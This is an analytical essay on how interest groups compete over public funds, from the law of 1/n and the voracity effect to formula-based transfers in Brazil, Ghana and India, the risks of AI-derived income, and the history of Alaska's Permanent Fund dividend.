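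Each of n groups wants to spend until the last dollar is worth 1/n of a dollar to it, so more groups should mean more waste. Political scientists call this prediction the law of 1/n.

Cash works differently. A dollar of basic income is worth about a dollar to the person who gets it, so the waste comes from raising the money. A group that pays a tenth of all taxes gains from a higher payment to its own members until raising one more dollar costs taxpayers $10, including the deadweight loss. If ten such groups all win the same increase, the payments cancel out and only the deadweight loss remains. The formula s × c × d leaves out these losses.

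### Evidence from legislatures

Members of the US Congress seem to weigh local benefits against their districts' share of the cost. In 1998, the House of Representatives voted 337 to 79 against removing 1,653 local transport projects, costing $9.5 billion, from a larger bill. Knight (2003), in *Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, compared each member's vote with how much the member's district would receive from the projects and pay for them in fuel taxes. Districts whose members voted to keep the projects stood to get $21 million on average, compared with less than $6 million for the others. Members were also less likely to support the projects if their districts paid more of the tax, though this effect was not statistically significant in several versions of the analysis.

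Knight then estimated that an efficient plan would have cost $5.0 billion, compared with the $7.5 billion cost of the projects he could assign to a single district. He put the loss at 96 cents for every dollar spent.

Knight's averages imply that about three-quarters of that loss came from districts that got too little, rather than from overspending. Districts with a seat on the transport committee received about three times the efficient amount, while 47 percent of the other districts received less than they should have. His formula for benefits makes the first dollars a district receives very valuable, so a district with no project adds a lot to the loss. Knight also notes that state governments may have filled some of the gaps. In an earlier study, the economist Robert Inman estimated the loss from federal grants at only 17 cents per dollar.

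Comparisons of whole governments have given little support to the law of 1/n. *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending* (Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues, 2022) combined 30 studies and found no robust evidence that larger legislatures spend more or less. Four of the studies compared places just above and just below a cutoff that determines the number of seats, which is usually a more reliable method. All four found that more legislators meant less spending.

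One possible reason is that the number of seats is a poor measure of how many groups can draw on a budget, because a strong mayor or a disciplined party can refuse requests whatever the size of the council. In *Districting and Government Overspending*, Baqir (2002) found that the link between the number of districts and spending did not hold in local governments that concentrated power in the executive. Elections also matter, since Aidt and Shvets (2011) found that legislators in seven American states brought less state money to their districts when term limits barred them from running again.

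### Why no division is safe from a majority

Groups also have to divide whatever the government spends. Suppose three groups of equal size share $90 by majority vote, starting with $30 each. Two of them can vote to take $45 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer $60 to one of them and keep $30, which leaves both better off. The group that now has nothing can offer the group with $30 a split of $45 each, and the bargaining can continue this way without end.

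However the fund is divided, at least one group receives something, and the others can vote to take it and share it among themselves. Under pure majority rule, the contestable share c would therefore always be 1.

Real legislatures have rules about who can make proposals, and these rules can produce a settled outcome. In a model by the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn, one member proposes a division and the others vote on it. Suppose five legislators are dividing $100, and a random draw decides who makes the next proposal if one fails. Before the draw, each can expect $20 on average. A proposer can therefore win a majority by offering two colleagues $20 each, keeping $60 and leaving the other two with nothing.

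The right to propose is then valuable in itself. In this example, the proposer gets $60, and the other four get an average of $10. Groups would therefore have good reason to compete for committee seats and chairmanships, as the extra road money for members of the transport committee suggests.

### Promising more to fewer voters

Candidates for office can also win by favoring some voters over others. In an example from *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999), the winner of an election controls a budget of one euro per voter, and can hand it out as cash or buy a public good, such as clean air, worth B euros to every voter.

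Suppose B is 1.5, so the public good is worth €1.50 to each voter, and two candidates both promise it. One of them could switch to promising €1.60 in cash to 62.5 percent of voters and nothing to the rest. Those voters prefer the cash, so the switch wins the election, and society loses 50 cents per voter. With two candidates, such offers can win unless the public good is worth more than €2 per voter. With five equally serious candidates and one vote per person, a fifth of the votes can be enough to win, so the threshold rises to €5. Under approval voting, where people can vote for as many candidates as they like, the threshold stays at €2 however many candidates run.

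If the budget is one euro per voter, an equal cash payment gives everyone one euro, and it can always be beaten by a promise of more money for fewer people. In *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, Myerson (1993) worked out what candidates would promise instead. Each candidate makes every voter a separate offer, and the offers must average one euro. In equilibrium, two candidates each spread their offers evenly between €0 and €2. An offer of x euros then beats a rival's offer with probability x/2, so any other way of dividing the same budget wins at most half the votes.

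With K candidates and one vote per person, the probability that a candidate offers a given voter no more than x is (x/K)^(1/(K−1)). The same formula describes spending in the all-pay auction. With five candidates, each offers the typical voter about 31 cents and a few voters nearly €5.

Unequal cash payments can reduce welfare even when total income stays the same. Suppose people have no other income and their satisfaction depends on the logarithm of the payment. A payment equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €2 averages €1, but it is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 74 cents. Welfare therefore falls by the equivalent of 26 percent of income, even though nobody has lobbied.

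In *Distributive consequences of plurality voting versus proportional representation*, Giertz used Myerson's model to calculate how unequal incomes would be after an election. For any given number of parties, plurality voting leads to more inequality than proportional representation. But plurality voting tends to leave only two serious parties, and proportional representation with more than five parties leads to slightly more inequality than plurality voting with two.

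Real voters are less mercenary than those in the model. They have party loyalties, distrust extravagant promises and may dislike a candidate who offers their neighbors nothing. Still, Myerson points to Brazil, where candidates from the same party compete with each other for votes, and many build a narrow personal following instead of appealing to all the party's supporters. An equal basic income would face the same pressure at every election if candidates were free to change it.

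### The voracity effect

A common pool can even turn a gain into a loss. Tornell and Lane (1994), in *Are Windfalls a Curse?*, tried to explain why some countries were in worse financial shape after the price of their exports soared. They called their explanation the voracity effect and developed it further in *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999).

In the 1994 model, n powerful groups, such as ministries, provinces, state-owned companies and unions, can take money from the same public fund. Each group decides how much to take and how much of that to spend immediately, then stores the rest where the others can't reach it. Money in the fund earns a return r, while money in private storage earns a lower return β, because groups store it by building useless factories, creating unneeded jobs or hiding cash abroad. The unneeded jobs protect a group's hold on the money because the people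 in them will work to keep their patron in power.

Let x be the fraction of the fund that each group takes per year. A dollar that one group leaves in the fund earns r but shrinks as the other n − 1 groups take their shares. In equilibrium, it does equally well in either place:

r − (n − 1)x = β, so x = (r − β)/(n − 1)

The fund grows at r − nx, which equals β − x. A higher return makes every group take more, so the fund grows more slowly. The table shows what happens if β is 3 percent and a windfall raises r from 5 to 7 percent:

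| Number of groups | Total taken before | Total taken after | Fund growth before | Fund growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 1% | −1% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 11 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

With two groups, the windfall adds 2 percentage points to the return, but the groups together take 4 points more. Each knows the other will take any extra money it leaves. Neither ends up better off, because each earns 3 percent wherever it keeps its wealth. The groups waste the whole windfall without spending anything on lobbying. In this model, the result is the same whether the windfall is temporary or permanent.

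If one group controls the budget, or all the groups cooperate, nobody needs to hide money from anyone else. The government then saves a temporary windfall so it can spend more for many years. Strong institutions have a similar effect if they stop groups from taking money from the fund at will.

The effect is largest with two groups and shrinks as their number rises, contrary to the law of 1/n. When a group has many rivals, their withdrawals already reduce the return on the fund to β, so each group takes little. The 1999 paper likewise found that spreading power more widely leads to faster growth. On this account, a post-labor society divided into two blocs, such as owners of capital and recipients of transfers, would be in more danger than one with many smaller groups.

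The result depends on how willing the groups are to postpone spending when returns rise, which economists measure by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. *Power, Growth, and the Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1996) found that the effect appears only if this elasticity is high enough. *The voracity effect revisited* (Strulik, 2012) pointed out that if the elasticity is below 1, which Strulik considers a mild condition, there is another equilibrium in which no group moves money into private storage. All the groups are better off in this equilibrium, and none can gain by moving money alone. Even with weak institutions, then, groups that expect each other to leave money in the fund might avoid the waste.

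### What countries did with their windfalls

Tornell and Lane tested their idea on seven countries. In 1975, a frost destroyed many coffee trees and raised the price of coffee. The windfall was worth 9 percent of GDP to Cameroon, where one authority controlled the budget. Cameroon's current account, which measures its net saving abroad, improved by 0.4 percent of GDP. In Costa Rica and Côte d'Ivoire, where several groups had a say, the windfalls were worth 11 and 20 percent of GDP. Both countries spent more than they gained, and their current accounts worsened by 1.7 and 5.7 percent of GDP.

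Nigeria's exports rose from $12 billion in 1978 to $28 billion in 1980, then fell back to $13 billion by 1982. State governments competed for the oil money, and the country built large steel mills in two regions. Each mill was supposed to cost $1 billion, but one cost $4 billion and the other $2 billion. Neither had run at more than a quarter of its capacity by the time Tornell and Lane wrote.

Seven cases are weak evidence, especially since Tornell and Lane relied on other scholars' judgments about who controlled each budget. Their classification is also hard to check, because they say that formal labels such as federalism or dictatorship do not predict the outcome. Cameroon, Indonesia under Suharto and Chile under Pinochet, their examples of unified control, were all authoritarian, and a ruler who saves a windfall may not share it with anyone.

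Later studies use better data. *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2017) examines bank deposits in tax havens. When a country's petroleum income rose for reasons outside its control, hidden deposits rose too, but only where checks on the government were weak. In autocracies, about 15 percent of the windfall ended up in secret accounts. Stolen money is a transfer, so the 15 percent is better evidence of the contestable share c than of the dissipation rate d.

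Two studies of Brazil compare municipalities within one country, which rules out many other explanations. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) found in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* that municipalities with more oil revenue reported spending more on public services. But surveys and official records showed that services and household incomes improved much less than the spending implied, if at all. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini and colleagues (2013) compared municipalities on either side of population thresholds at which federal transfers jump. Larger transfers led to more corruption and to less qualified candidates for mayor. Population determined the payments, so mayors had little reason to lobby for them, but the money still made the office more attractive to people who wanted to misuse it.

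Oil money may also affect what people study. In a study of 69 countries, *Oil, governance and the (mis)allocation of talent in developing countries*, Christian Ebeke, Luc Désiré Omgba and Rachid Laajaj (2015) found that where institutions were weak, oil was associated with more students choosing law, business and social sciences over engineering. Unlike theft, this shift in what students choose uses real resources.

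### Would AI income act like oil income?

A rentier state is a country that lives mainly on income from natural resources. According to rentier-state theory, its government doesn't need to tax ordinary people, so it has less reason to listen to them or to help them become more productive. Some scholars expect such a government to buy political peace with generous welfare programs, while others expect a small elite to keep nearly all the money.

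Some writers on AI predict an "intelligence curse" that works the same way. Advanced AI takes a lot of capital to build, so a few companies and states may control it, as with oil. If those companies and states got their income from machines, having educated and healthy citizens would no longer increase tax revenue or profit. Governments and companies would then stop investing in people, who would have no other way to support themselves.

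Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about a worst case, which he calls a tail risk. He shares the worry Trammell and Ho describe, that elites accepted democracy partly because they needed workers. He adds that surveillance would make revolt harder, citing research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these systems helped suppress it. He concludes that elites would have no incentive to support a universal basic income.

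In that scenario, most people's main problem would be getting too little rather than wasting resources in a contest. If a ruler were so secure that nobody could challenge the division, c and the loss measured by s × c × d would both be close to zero, but most people could still be destitute.

Some oil states have treated their citizens better. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to only 109. Part of the difference is that Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began in the 1990s, but its president's circle also kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share resource income when they fear a revolt, and that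 this explains why most Gulf monarchies built welfare states.

Democracies have a better record. Norway already had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when it found oil. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This fits the evidence on hidden deposits. Economists still dispute how robust the link is between natural resources and slow growth.

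AI income would be harder for a government to collect than oil income. An oil field can't move, and in most countries the state owns it. An AI company can assign its intellectual property to a subsidiary in a tax haven, which moves profit there by charging the rest of the company to use it. Carvalho also imagines a wealthy family that stops selling cars and uses its factory to build robots that grow its food and clean its house. Nothing is bought or sold, so a sales or income tax has nothing to apply to.

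A government in this position would have to bargain with the owners of AI, and Carvalho expects them to demand a say over what the government finances. They would be one of the powerful groups in the voracity model, except that they could also keep money out of the public fund. The fund might therefore be small even if the economy were very rich.

How concentrated AI income becomes also depends on what advanced AI costs to build and run. Carvalho considers a scenario in which anyone can do both cheaply, and thought the January 2025 release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had made it more likely. The leading developers would then have much less market power, although companies that sell AI applications could still become dominant. Oil deposits, by contrast, belong to whoever controls the land or seabed above them.

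The comparison with oil may be too optimistic in one respect. Even a rentier state needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI could replace them too, rulers would have much less reason to fear a revolt, and that fear seems to have made some Gulf rulers generous.

But many oil exporters were poor and had weak governments when the money arrived. Established democracies would already have courts, tax agencies, and voters who expect public pensions and health care. Carvalho's scenario requires those institutions to break down first. As long as elections decide who governs, the votes of people without jobs remain valuable to politicians, although Myerson's model suggests that politicians might court only some of these voters.

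## Whether equal shares and fixed formulas remove the contest

A law requiring equal shares stops politicians from paying some voters more than others, which gives each recipient less reason to lobby. Suppose a public fund pays a million people equal shares. If lobbying adds $1 million to the fund, each recipient gets $1 more, which is not worth the time it takes to write a letter. If the law let lobbyists steer the same $1 million to 1,000 people, each of them would get $1,000, and together they could easily afford a lawyer.

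An equal share is hard to defend because each recipient loses little when a small group takes money from the fund. If 1,000 people in a population of one million take $1 million, they gain $1,000 each and everyone else loses about $1, which few will fight over. The fund therefore needs some protection other than lobbying by its recipients.

### Equal treatment as a constitutional rule

In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), the economists James Buchanan and Roger Congleton argue that a constitution should provide that protection by forbidding majorities to treat people or groups differently. They expect an unconstrained majority to serve its own members at everyone else's expense. Their case rests partly on fairness but mainly on efficiency. In the earlier example of three groups dividing $90, the only division anyone could propose under such a rule would be $30 each, so no two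 groups could gain by allying against the third.

Lehto and Meadowcroft (2020), in *Welfare without rent seeking?*, draw on a numerical example that Buchanan published in 1975. If two people respect each other's rights, A gets 19 and B gets 7. If A exploits B, A gets 22 and B gets 1. If neither respects the other's rights, A gets 9 and B gets 2. Buchanan first thought that exploitation could not last, because B would do better by fighting back. He later worried that B might dread disorder so much that it is worth 0 to B, who would then put up with 1, leaving the two with a total of 23 instead of 26. Democracies can get stuck in exploitation in a similar way, because nearly everyone belongs to a winning coalition at some point and expects something from the next one.

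Buchanan proposed that the welfare state pay everyone an equal, unconditional "demogrant", funded by a flat tax and written into the constitution. The flat tax matters as much as the equal payment because, without it, a majority could still vote itself lower taxes even if it could not vote itself larger payments.

Even with a demogrant, people can still fight over the tax rate that funds it. In their book chapter *Generality and redistribution* (1998), Buchanan and Congleton accept that transfers can never be fully general, because they always create net payers and net recipients. Suppose 165 of every 166 people have an income of $40,000 and the other has $10 million, so the average is $100,000. Raising a flat tax by one percentage point would fund another $1,000 per person. Ignoring any deadweight loss, each person with $40,000 would gain $600 and the rich person would lose $99,000.

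The recipients would win a vote on the tax rate by 165 to 1, but in the lottery model with free riding, the rich side wins 99.4 percent of the time because it has 165 times as much at stake per person. In his review *On Treating Like Cases Alike*, the philosopher Anthony de Jasay summarized the book's promise as a politics in which coalitions "could no longer take wealth from one another". Coalitions can still do this under a single tax rate and a single payment, but only by changing the tax rate.

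### Why efficient payments can attract more competition

Economists usually prefer cash to subsidies and price controls because cash distorts behavior less, but Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman found a drawback in 1997. In their model, organized groups offer politicians contributions in return for policies. If the government can make targeted lump-sum payments, which cause no deadweight loss, the groups lobby only for those. The resulting policy is efficient, but the groups are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and the politicians get all the gains.

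Inefficient ways of redistributing money limit how far politicians can play groups off against each other. In a simplified case, two groups have $100 each, and the government can move cash between them freely. A group that contributes nothing to politicians could lose its whole $100 to the other, so both contribute heavily to protect themselves. If the government's only tool is a tax that can raise at most $30 from a group before its members stop producing, neither group can lose more than $30.

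Contributions, like bribes, are transfers rather than losses, but competition for them can also use up resources inside the government. Hillman and Long describe bureaucracies in which officials pass part of their bribes up to their superiors and compete for the money at each level.

A post-labor government that relied on cash transfers would have the tool that Dixit, Grossman and Helpman describe. Replacing cash with a less efficient kind of transfer would be a poor solution, since hidden and inefficient favors can waste more than the lobbying they prevent. An equal-share rule keeps the cash transfers but stops the government from choosing who gets more.

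### What equal shares leave open

Suppose a fund pays $20,000 a year to each of a million people, or $20 billion in total. Even if the law guarantees equal shares, people can still compete over at least six things:

- The size of the pool. Moving 1 percent of it to hospitals or the army costs each recipient $200, while the contractors who would get the money may each have millions at stake.
- The formula's parameters, such as how payments keep up with prices and whether children count in full. If a quarter of the people are children and the law cuts them to half shares, a couple with three children loses $20,000 a year and a childless couple gains about $5,700.
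- Eligibility. Excluding a tenth of the people raises everyone else's payment by about $2,200 and costs each excluded person $20,000.
- The tax base. An exemption for one type of asset is worth a great deal to its owners and costs everyone else very little.
- Control of the fund. At a 5 percent return, it takes $400 billion in assets to pay out $20 billion a year. Anyone who can decide where 1 percent of that goes directs $4 billion of investment.
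- Special payments outside the formula, such as regional supplements or emergency grants.

Tax exemptions, investment decisions and special payments concentrate their gains on a few people, so they encourage the organized lobbying that equal shares are supposed to prevent. By contrast, people excluded from the equal shares have far more at stake than those who gain from their exclusion, but they may have no vote.

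### Brazil's population brackets

No country has run a large equal-share system under the kind of constitutional rule Buchanan wanted, but several use formulas to divide money among local governments. Local governments are fewer and better organized than citizens, so these formulas probably face more pressure than a basic income would.

Litschig (2012), in *Are Rules-based Government Programs Shielded from Special-Interest Politics?*, studied a Brazilian fund that provides about half the revenue of small and medium-sized municipalities. Each municipality gets a coefficient that depends on its population, and its payment is:

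payment = (its coefficient / sum of coefficients in its state) × its state's share of the fund

The coefficient rises in steps across 18 population brackets. It is 0.6 for towns with up to 10,188 inhabitants and 0.8 for those with 10,189 to 13,584, so one extra resident can raise a town's payment by about a third. Because each state's share is fixed, the extra money comes from the state's other municipalities.

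Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues used the same kind of population threshold in their study of corruption. Mayors could not easily change the brackets, but the population figures were more open to manipulation. Between censuses, Brazil's statistical agency estimates each municipality's population. Its 1989 estimates look smooth around the thresholds, but its 1991 estimates have gaps just below them and spikes just above. The agency gave 1,870 municipalities, 42 percent of those in the program, one of 18 exact population figures.

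An innocent practice, such as rounding up towns that had narrowly missed a threshold to avoid complaints, would not fully explain the spikes, because they contain too many towns to have come only from the gaps. The revisions also made the figures less accurate. Litschig compared the brackets of the towns at the spikes with those that the 1991 census would have implied. The 1989 estimates would have put 31 percent of these towns in too high a bracket, while the 1991 estimates put 80 percent in one.

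Politics seems to explain part of the pattern. Municipalities where right-wing parties and their rivals were about equally popular were 16 percentage points more likely to get a favorable estimate than opposition strongholds, and 8 points more likely than the conservative government's own strongholds. Litschig found no such pattern in the 1985 estimates, the last made under the military government. Municipalities that were above a threshold in 1991 received about $3.6 million more on average over the decade. For small municipalities, the difference was worth about 15 percent of the yearly budget.

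A real census did not solve the problem. In *O FPM e a Estranha Distribuição da População dos Pequenos Municípios Brasileiros*, Monasterio (2013) estimated that the 2010 census put 192 of 3,565 municipalities in the wrong bracket, which misallocated more than $100 million that year. He found the same distortion in earlier censuses, though Litschig found none in the 1991 count. A formula without steps would give towns less reason to cheat near a threshold, but every town would then gain a little from each invented resident.

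### Ghana's changing formula

Ghana's constitution requires at least 5 percent of national revenue to go to local governments through the District Assemblies Common Fund (Hanson 2026, *Strengthening state effectiveness through fiscal decentralisation*). Parliament approves a formula for dividing it. Banful (2011), in *Do formula-based intergovernmental transfer mechanisms eliminate politically motivated targeting?*, found that a district's politics still affected its payments. From 1994 to 2005, districts where the two main parties had been close in the last presidential election received more.

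In a policy note for IFPRI, a food policy research institute, Banful explains that the president appoints the administrator who proposes the formula and can reward or punish members of parliament for their votes. The formula changed every year of the study except 1995, and the changes tended to favor closely contested districts. The government could therefore choose which districts would gain while applying the same formula to all of them, without falsifying the data.

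Later studies found different beneficiaries. Brunnschweiler and Obeng (2020), in *Rewarding Allegiance*, found that districts whose member of parliament belonged to the ruling party received more. *Intergovernmental fiscal transfers and tactical political maneuverings* covered the same period, 1994 to 2014, and found that payments rose 8.4 percent in election years and that swing districts got 5.2 percent more than others. Both findings could be true, since a government can reward allies and court undecided voters at the same time.

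Governments have also changed the size of the pool, even though the constitution sets a minimum. Local assemblies received more than GH¢5 billion in 2025, compared with GH¢390 million allocated in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026), which quotes the minister responsible. *GH¢24.8 Billion Has Been Paid To Fund The Economy Since January* (2026) reports that, according to Ghana's finance minister, the state used to cap its payments to this and similar funds, pay late and run up arrears. Both ministers were praising their own government, but a fixed share of revenue could hardly grow almost thirteenfold in a year if the earlier payments had been complete.

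Some of the money in Ghana's fund also bypasses the formula. *A study towards deepening fiscal decentralization for effective local service* (2023) found that the government deducted money from the fund for various programs on a "generally ad-hoc basis". Politicians have found ways around the fund's guaranteed minimum, its formula and the vote in parliament.

### India's two commissions

India's transfers to its states can be used to compare formulas written by politicians with those written by outside experts. Khemani's *Partisan Politics and Intergovernmental Transfers in India* (2003), a forerunner of *Does delegation of fiscal policy to an independent agency make a difference?* (2007), examined payments to 15 large states from 1972 to 1995. The Finance Commission, a constitutional body of experts appointed every five years, divided shared taxes and some grants. The Planning Commission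 distributed other grants and loans under a formula set by a council of national and state politicians that the prime minister chaired.

States governed by the national ruling party received about 10 percent more than average under the politicians' formula and about 13 percent less under the experts' formula. The politicians' formula especially favored governed states where the party held few seats in the national parliament and so had more to win. Those where it held only a quarter of the state's seats got about 30 percent more than average.

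The Finance Commission result is odd because an impartial body would have no reason to favor the opposition. Khemani suggests that the commission was helping states that were short of money because they had been left out of other transfers. If so, it only partly succeeded, since friendly states where the ruling party held half the seats or fewer still received 4 to 18 percent more than average across both channels combined. The commission's independence was also limited, as some members reportedly left midway through their terms for coveted government jobs.

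India's national ministries also gave discretionary grants for specific projects. Khemani found little sign that politics affected how much each state received, except that opposition-run states received 12 to 25 percent more if the ruling party held most of their seats in the national parliament. Favoritism could be greater within states, because ministries choose projects district by district.

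In all three countries, politics moved payments by roughly 5 to 30 percent, whereas pure majority rule would allow it to move the whole amount. This suggests formulas keep the contestable share c well below 1. The figures don't estimate c directly, because people may have been able to redirect more than they did. The studies also don't measure what anyone spent trying to influence the payments, so they provide no evidence about the dissipation rate d.

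### How hard the rule is to change

Banful (2009), in *Do institutions limit clientelism?*, concluded that a formula's resistance to pressure depends largely on how and when politicians can alter it. The harder it is to change, the longer a winner keeps the gains. Suppose a group can win an extra $1 billion a year, paid at the end of each year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. The durations in the table are examples:

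| Arrangement | What a change requires | How long a win lasts | Value of the win today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual vote | A majority in the yearly budget | 1 year | $0.95 billion |
| Independent body | New members or a new ruling | 5 years | $4.3 billion |
| Statutory formula | A new law | 10 years | $7.7 billion |
| Constitutional rule | A supermajority or referendum | Forever | $20 billion |

If each contest uses up half the prize, all four arrangements use up the same amount over time, as with the dairy subsidies that came up for renewal every year. Making a rule harder to change saves resources only if it also shrinks the prize or the fraction of it that people spend competing. An equal-share rule can shrink the prize because it gives no group $1 billion more than the others, whereas entrenching an unequal rule makes contests less frequent but larger.

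The legal form also matters less than whether people believe the rule will last. A constitutional clause that pays $1 billion a year is worth $6 billion if it has a one-in-ten chance of repeal each year, which is less than a statute that pays the same amount and that everyone trusts for ten years. A statutory formula offers little security if legislators can pass a budget that disregards it, as Alaska's legislators have done with the state's dividend formula.

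An independent body can respond to events without a new law, and politicians cannot easily dictate its decisions. But groups then have a reason to compete over appointments, and members might favor their own region or profession. The evidence from India supports such bodies, but it covers only one commission.

### The contest at the founding

Entrenching a rule can shift the contest to the time when the rule is written. A constitutional clause worth $1 billion a year to some group is worth $20 billion when it is adopted, so at a dissipation rate of 0.5, the contest over its adoption alone would use up $10 billion. Universal basic capital similarly raises the stakes at the founding, because it distributes assets once instead of income every year.

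Buchanan answered that constitutions differ from ordinary laws. He and Tullock argued in 1962 that people choose lasting rules behind a "veil of uncertainty". Since people can't tell which rules will help them decades later, they have reason to choose fair ones.

The strength of this argument depends on how uncertain people are, because the veil reduces the stakes only in proportion to their uncertainty. Suppose a clause will take $100 from one group and give it to another. A founder who is equally likely to end up in either group expects to gain nothing. A founder with a 60 percent chance of being in the favored group expects to gain $20, and one with a 90 percent chance expects to gain $80.

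Uncertainty about the distant future reduces the contest less than it might seem to, because discounting gives the near future so much weight. Of the $20 billion, $7.7 billion comes from the first ten years. People who know where they will stand for the next decade have that much to fight over, even if they know nothing about where they will stand afterward.

Uncertainty about who will gain or lose would protect some decisions better than others. Young founders know that they will grow old, so they might set pensions fairly. But the owner of a large AI company would have little doubt about whether to support a capital tax, and citizens know that they are not immigrants. Lehto and Meadowcroft suggest that people in today's democracies can't tell exactly whether they gain or lose overall, because governments tax and pay nearly everyone in so many ways. In a post-labor economy with one flat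 tax and one equal payment, anyone could easily work this out.

History also gives little reason to expect that equal shares or fixed formulas would be adopted calmly. In 1972, the Democratic presidential candidate George McGovern proposed paying every American $1,000 a year, and lost the election. President Nixon's rival plan for a guaranteed income failed in the Senate. The effort eventually produced the Earned Income Tax Credit, which is neither universal nor unconditional. In Switzerland, only 23 percent of voters supported a basic income in a 2016 referendum. Brazil's military government created its municipal fund partly to take control of public money away from the traditional elite, so it was hardly acting from behind a veil of ignorance.

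A founding contest could still waste less than the alternative. It is hard to write a rule that benefits only a few when two-thirds of voters must approve it. Groups also can't easily borrow $10 billion against a privilege they have not yet won. But groups that normally ignore politics might join in, because they would know that losers might never get a second chance.

### What a rigid rule costs

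The most obvious problem with equal shares is that people's needs differ. Suppose everyone receives $20,000, but one person in twenty has a disability that costs another $20,000 a year. Paying everyone $40,000 would cover these needs but double the budget. Paying a supplement only to those who need it would add an average of $1,000 per person across the population. Officials would then have to judge claims, and people would compete over the criteria, but the supplements would make up less than 5 percent of all payments. Accepting that much competition seems better than leaving disabled people without care.

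Sudden drops in revenue are harder to plan for. If revenue falls by 30 percent and the law guarantees a fixed share of it, a person who lives on a $20,000 payment gets $14,000 instead. If the law guarantees a fixed amount, the government has to cover the missing $6,000 per person by borrowing or cutting services. Basing payments on average revenue over several years would make the drop more gradual, though people could then argue over how many years to count.

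Growth can make a fixed payment small relative to average income. If average income is $100,000, a $20,000 payment is 20 percent of it. If average income then grows 7 percent a year for 30 years, the same payment is 2.6 percent of it. To keep up, recipients would have to campaign for increases, which is the contest the rule was supposed to end. A fixed share of national income avoids this problem, but it would raise the payment to about $152,000 even if people came to prefer spending more of the money on hospitals or research.

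Freezing a formula can also protect the results of earlier manipulation. When Brazil published its 1991 census figures in 1993, most municipalities were due to drop to a lower coefficient, because the law required the population thresholds to rise with national population and these towns had grown more slowly. Congress froze both the coefficients and the thresholds. This spared slow-growing towns a sudden loss, but it let towns keep what they had gained from the inflated population estimates. A 1997 law scheduled the excess to be phased out over five years starting in 1999, but a 2001 law postponed the full correction to 2008.

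## Alaska's dividend from 1976 to 2026

Alaska has used a formula to pay people directly, rather than to pay governments as Brazil, Ghana and India do. Since 1982, nearly every resident has received an equal yearly dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund, a sovereign wealth fund built from oil money. The shares have stayed equal, but since 2016 politicians have decided their size each year. The 2026 dividend was less than a third of what the formula in state law called for.

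### What the constitution protects

Alaska's entire budget was $124 million in 1969. In the 1981 fiscal year, the state received $3.7 billion from petroleum, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Governor Jay Hammond had expected this revenue and wanted to save part of it for later generations before the government could waste it. The state's constitution forbids earmarking revenue, which its framers considered "a fiscal evil", so Hammond needed an amendment, which voters approved in 1976.

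The amendment puts at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and some similar revenue into the Permanent Fund. The state may only invest this principal, and spending any of it would take another amendment. The amendment does not protect the fund's income in this way. The drafters wanted later legislatures to have "maximum flexibility" in using it and mentioned a dividend as one possibility, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Legislators keep the income in a separate account, the earnings reserve, which they can spend through the ordinary budget.

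The dividend therefore rests on a statute, whose formula has three steps:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and take 21 percent of it.
2. Move half of that amount into a dividend account.
3. Divide the account by the number of eligible residents.

In 2016, legislators approved a transfer of $1.362 billion under this formula, which would have given each eligible resident about $2,050. The formula pays out half of 21 percent of the fund's income over five years, or slightly more than half of what the fund earns in an average year. The 2016 transfer therefore implies a five-year income of about $12.97 billion.

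Averaging over five years only partly smooths the payments. According to the Alaska Department of Revenue, the dividend was $331 in 1984, $2,069 in 2008, $878 in 2012 and $2,072 in 2015.

### Why the shares are equal

The legislature's first plan, from 1980, would have given each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. Someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050. Residents who had arrived in 1978 sued, and in 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court struck the plan down 8 to 1 for violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The court objected to permanent classes of citizens based on when they arrived, and warned that a state could use the same reasoning to ration university tuition discounts or government jobs. Alaska then paid everyone $1,000.

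Alaska had argued that unequal shares would protect the fund. Under equal shares, it said, population growth would shrink each share, so current residents would press for quick profits from risky investments and for faster oil extraction. This is a common-pool argument, since each resident would gain now and leave much of the cost to later arrivals. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the argument was right, but said that extra payments for the years before 1980 could not serve that purpose in any case. Equal shares have not emptied the fund, which is now the largest sovereign wealth fund in the United States, according to the Alaska Legislature's *The Impact of Constitutionalizing the POMV and Capping the Draw*. The constitutional lock on the principal may have done more to preserve the fund than residents' patience.

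The ruling stopped any majority in Alaska from favoring old residents over new ones in this way, which is close to the rule Buchanan wanted. But it left the size of the dividend to ordinary politics.

### The 2016 veto and the 2017 ruling

For 34 years, the state paid what the formula required. Legislators approved the transfer each year in case the constitution required it, but they did not change the amount. This was easy while oil paid for the government. Then the price of oil collapsed. The 2015 dividend of $2,072 was the largest yet, and the state expected to pay it to 644,511 people, according to Oil & Gas 360's *$2,072 to each citizen is largest payment ever*. Governor Bill Walker said at the announcement that the dividends would cost more than the state's schools, in a year with a deficit of about $3 billion (KNOM, *Alaska's 2015 PFD is $2,072*, 2015).

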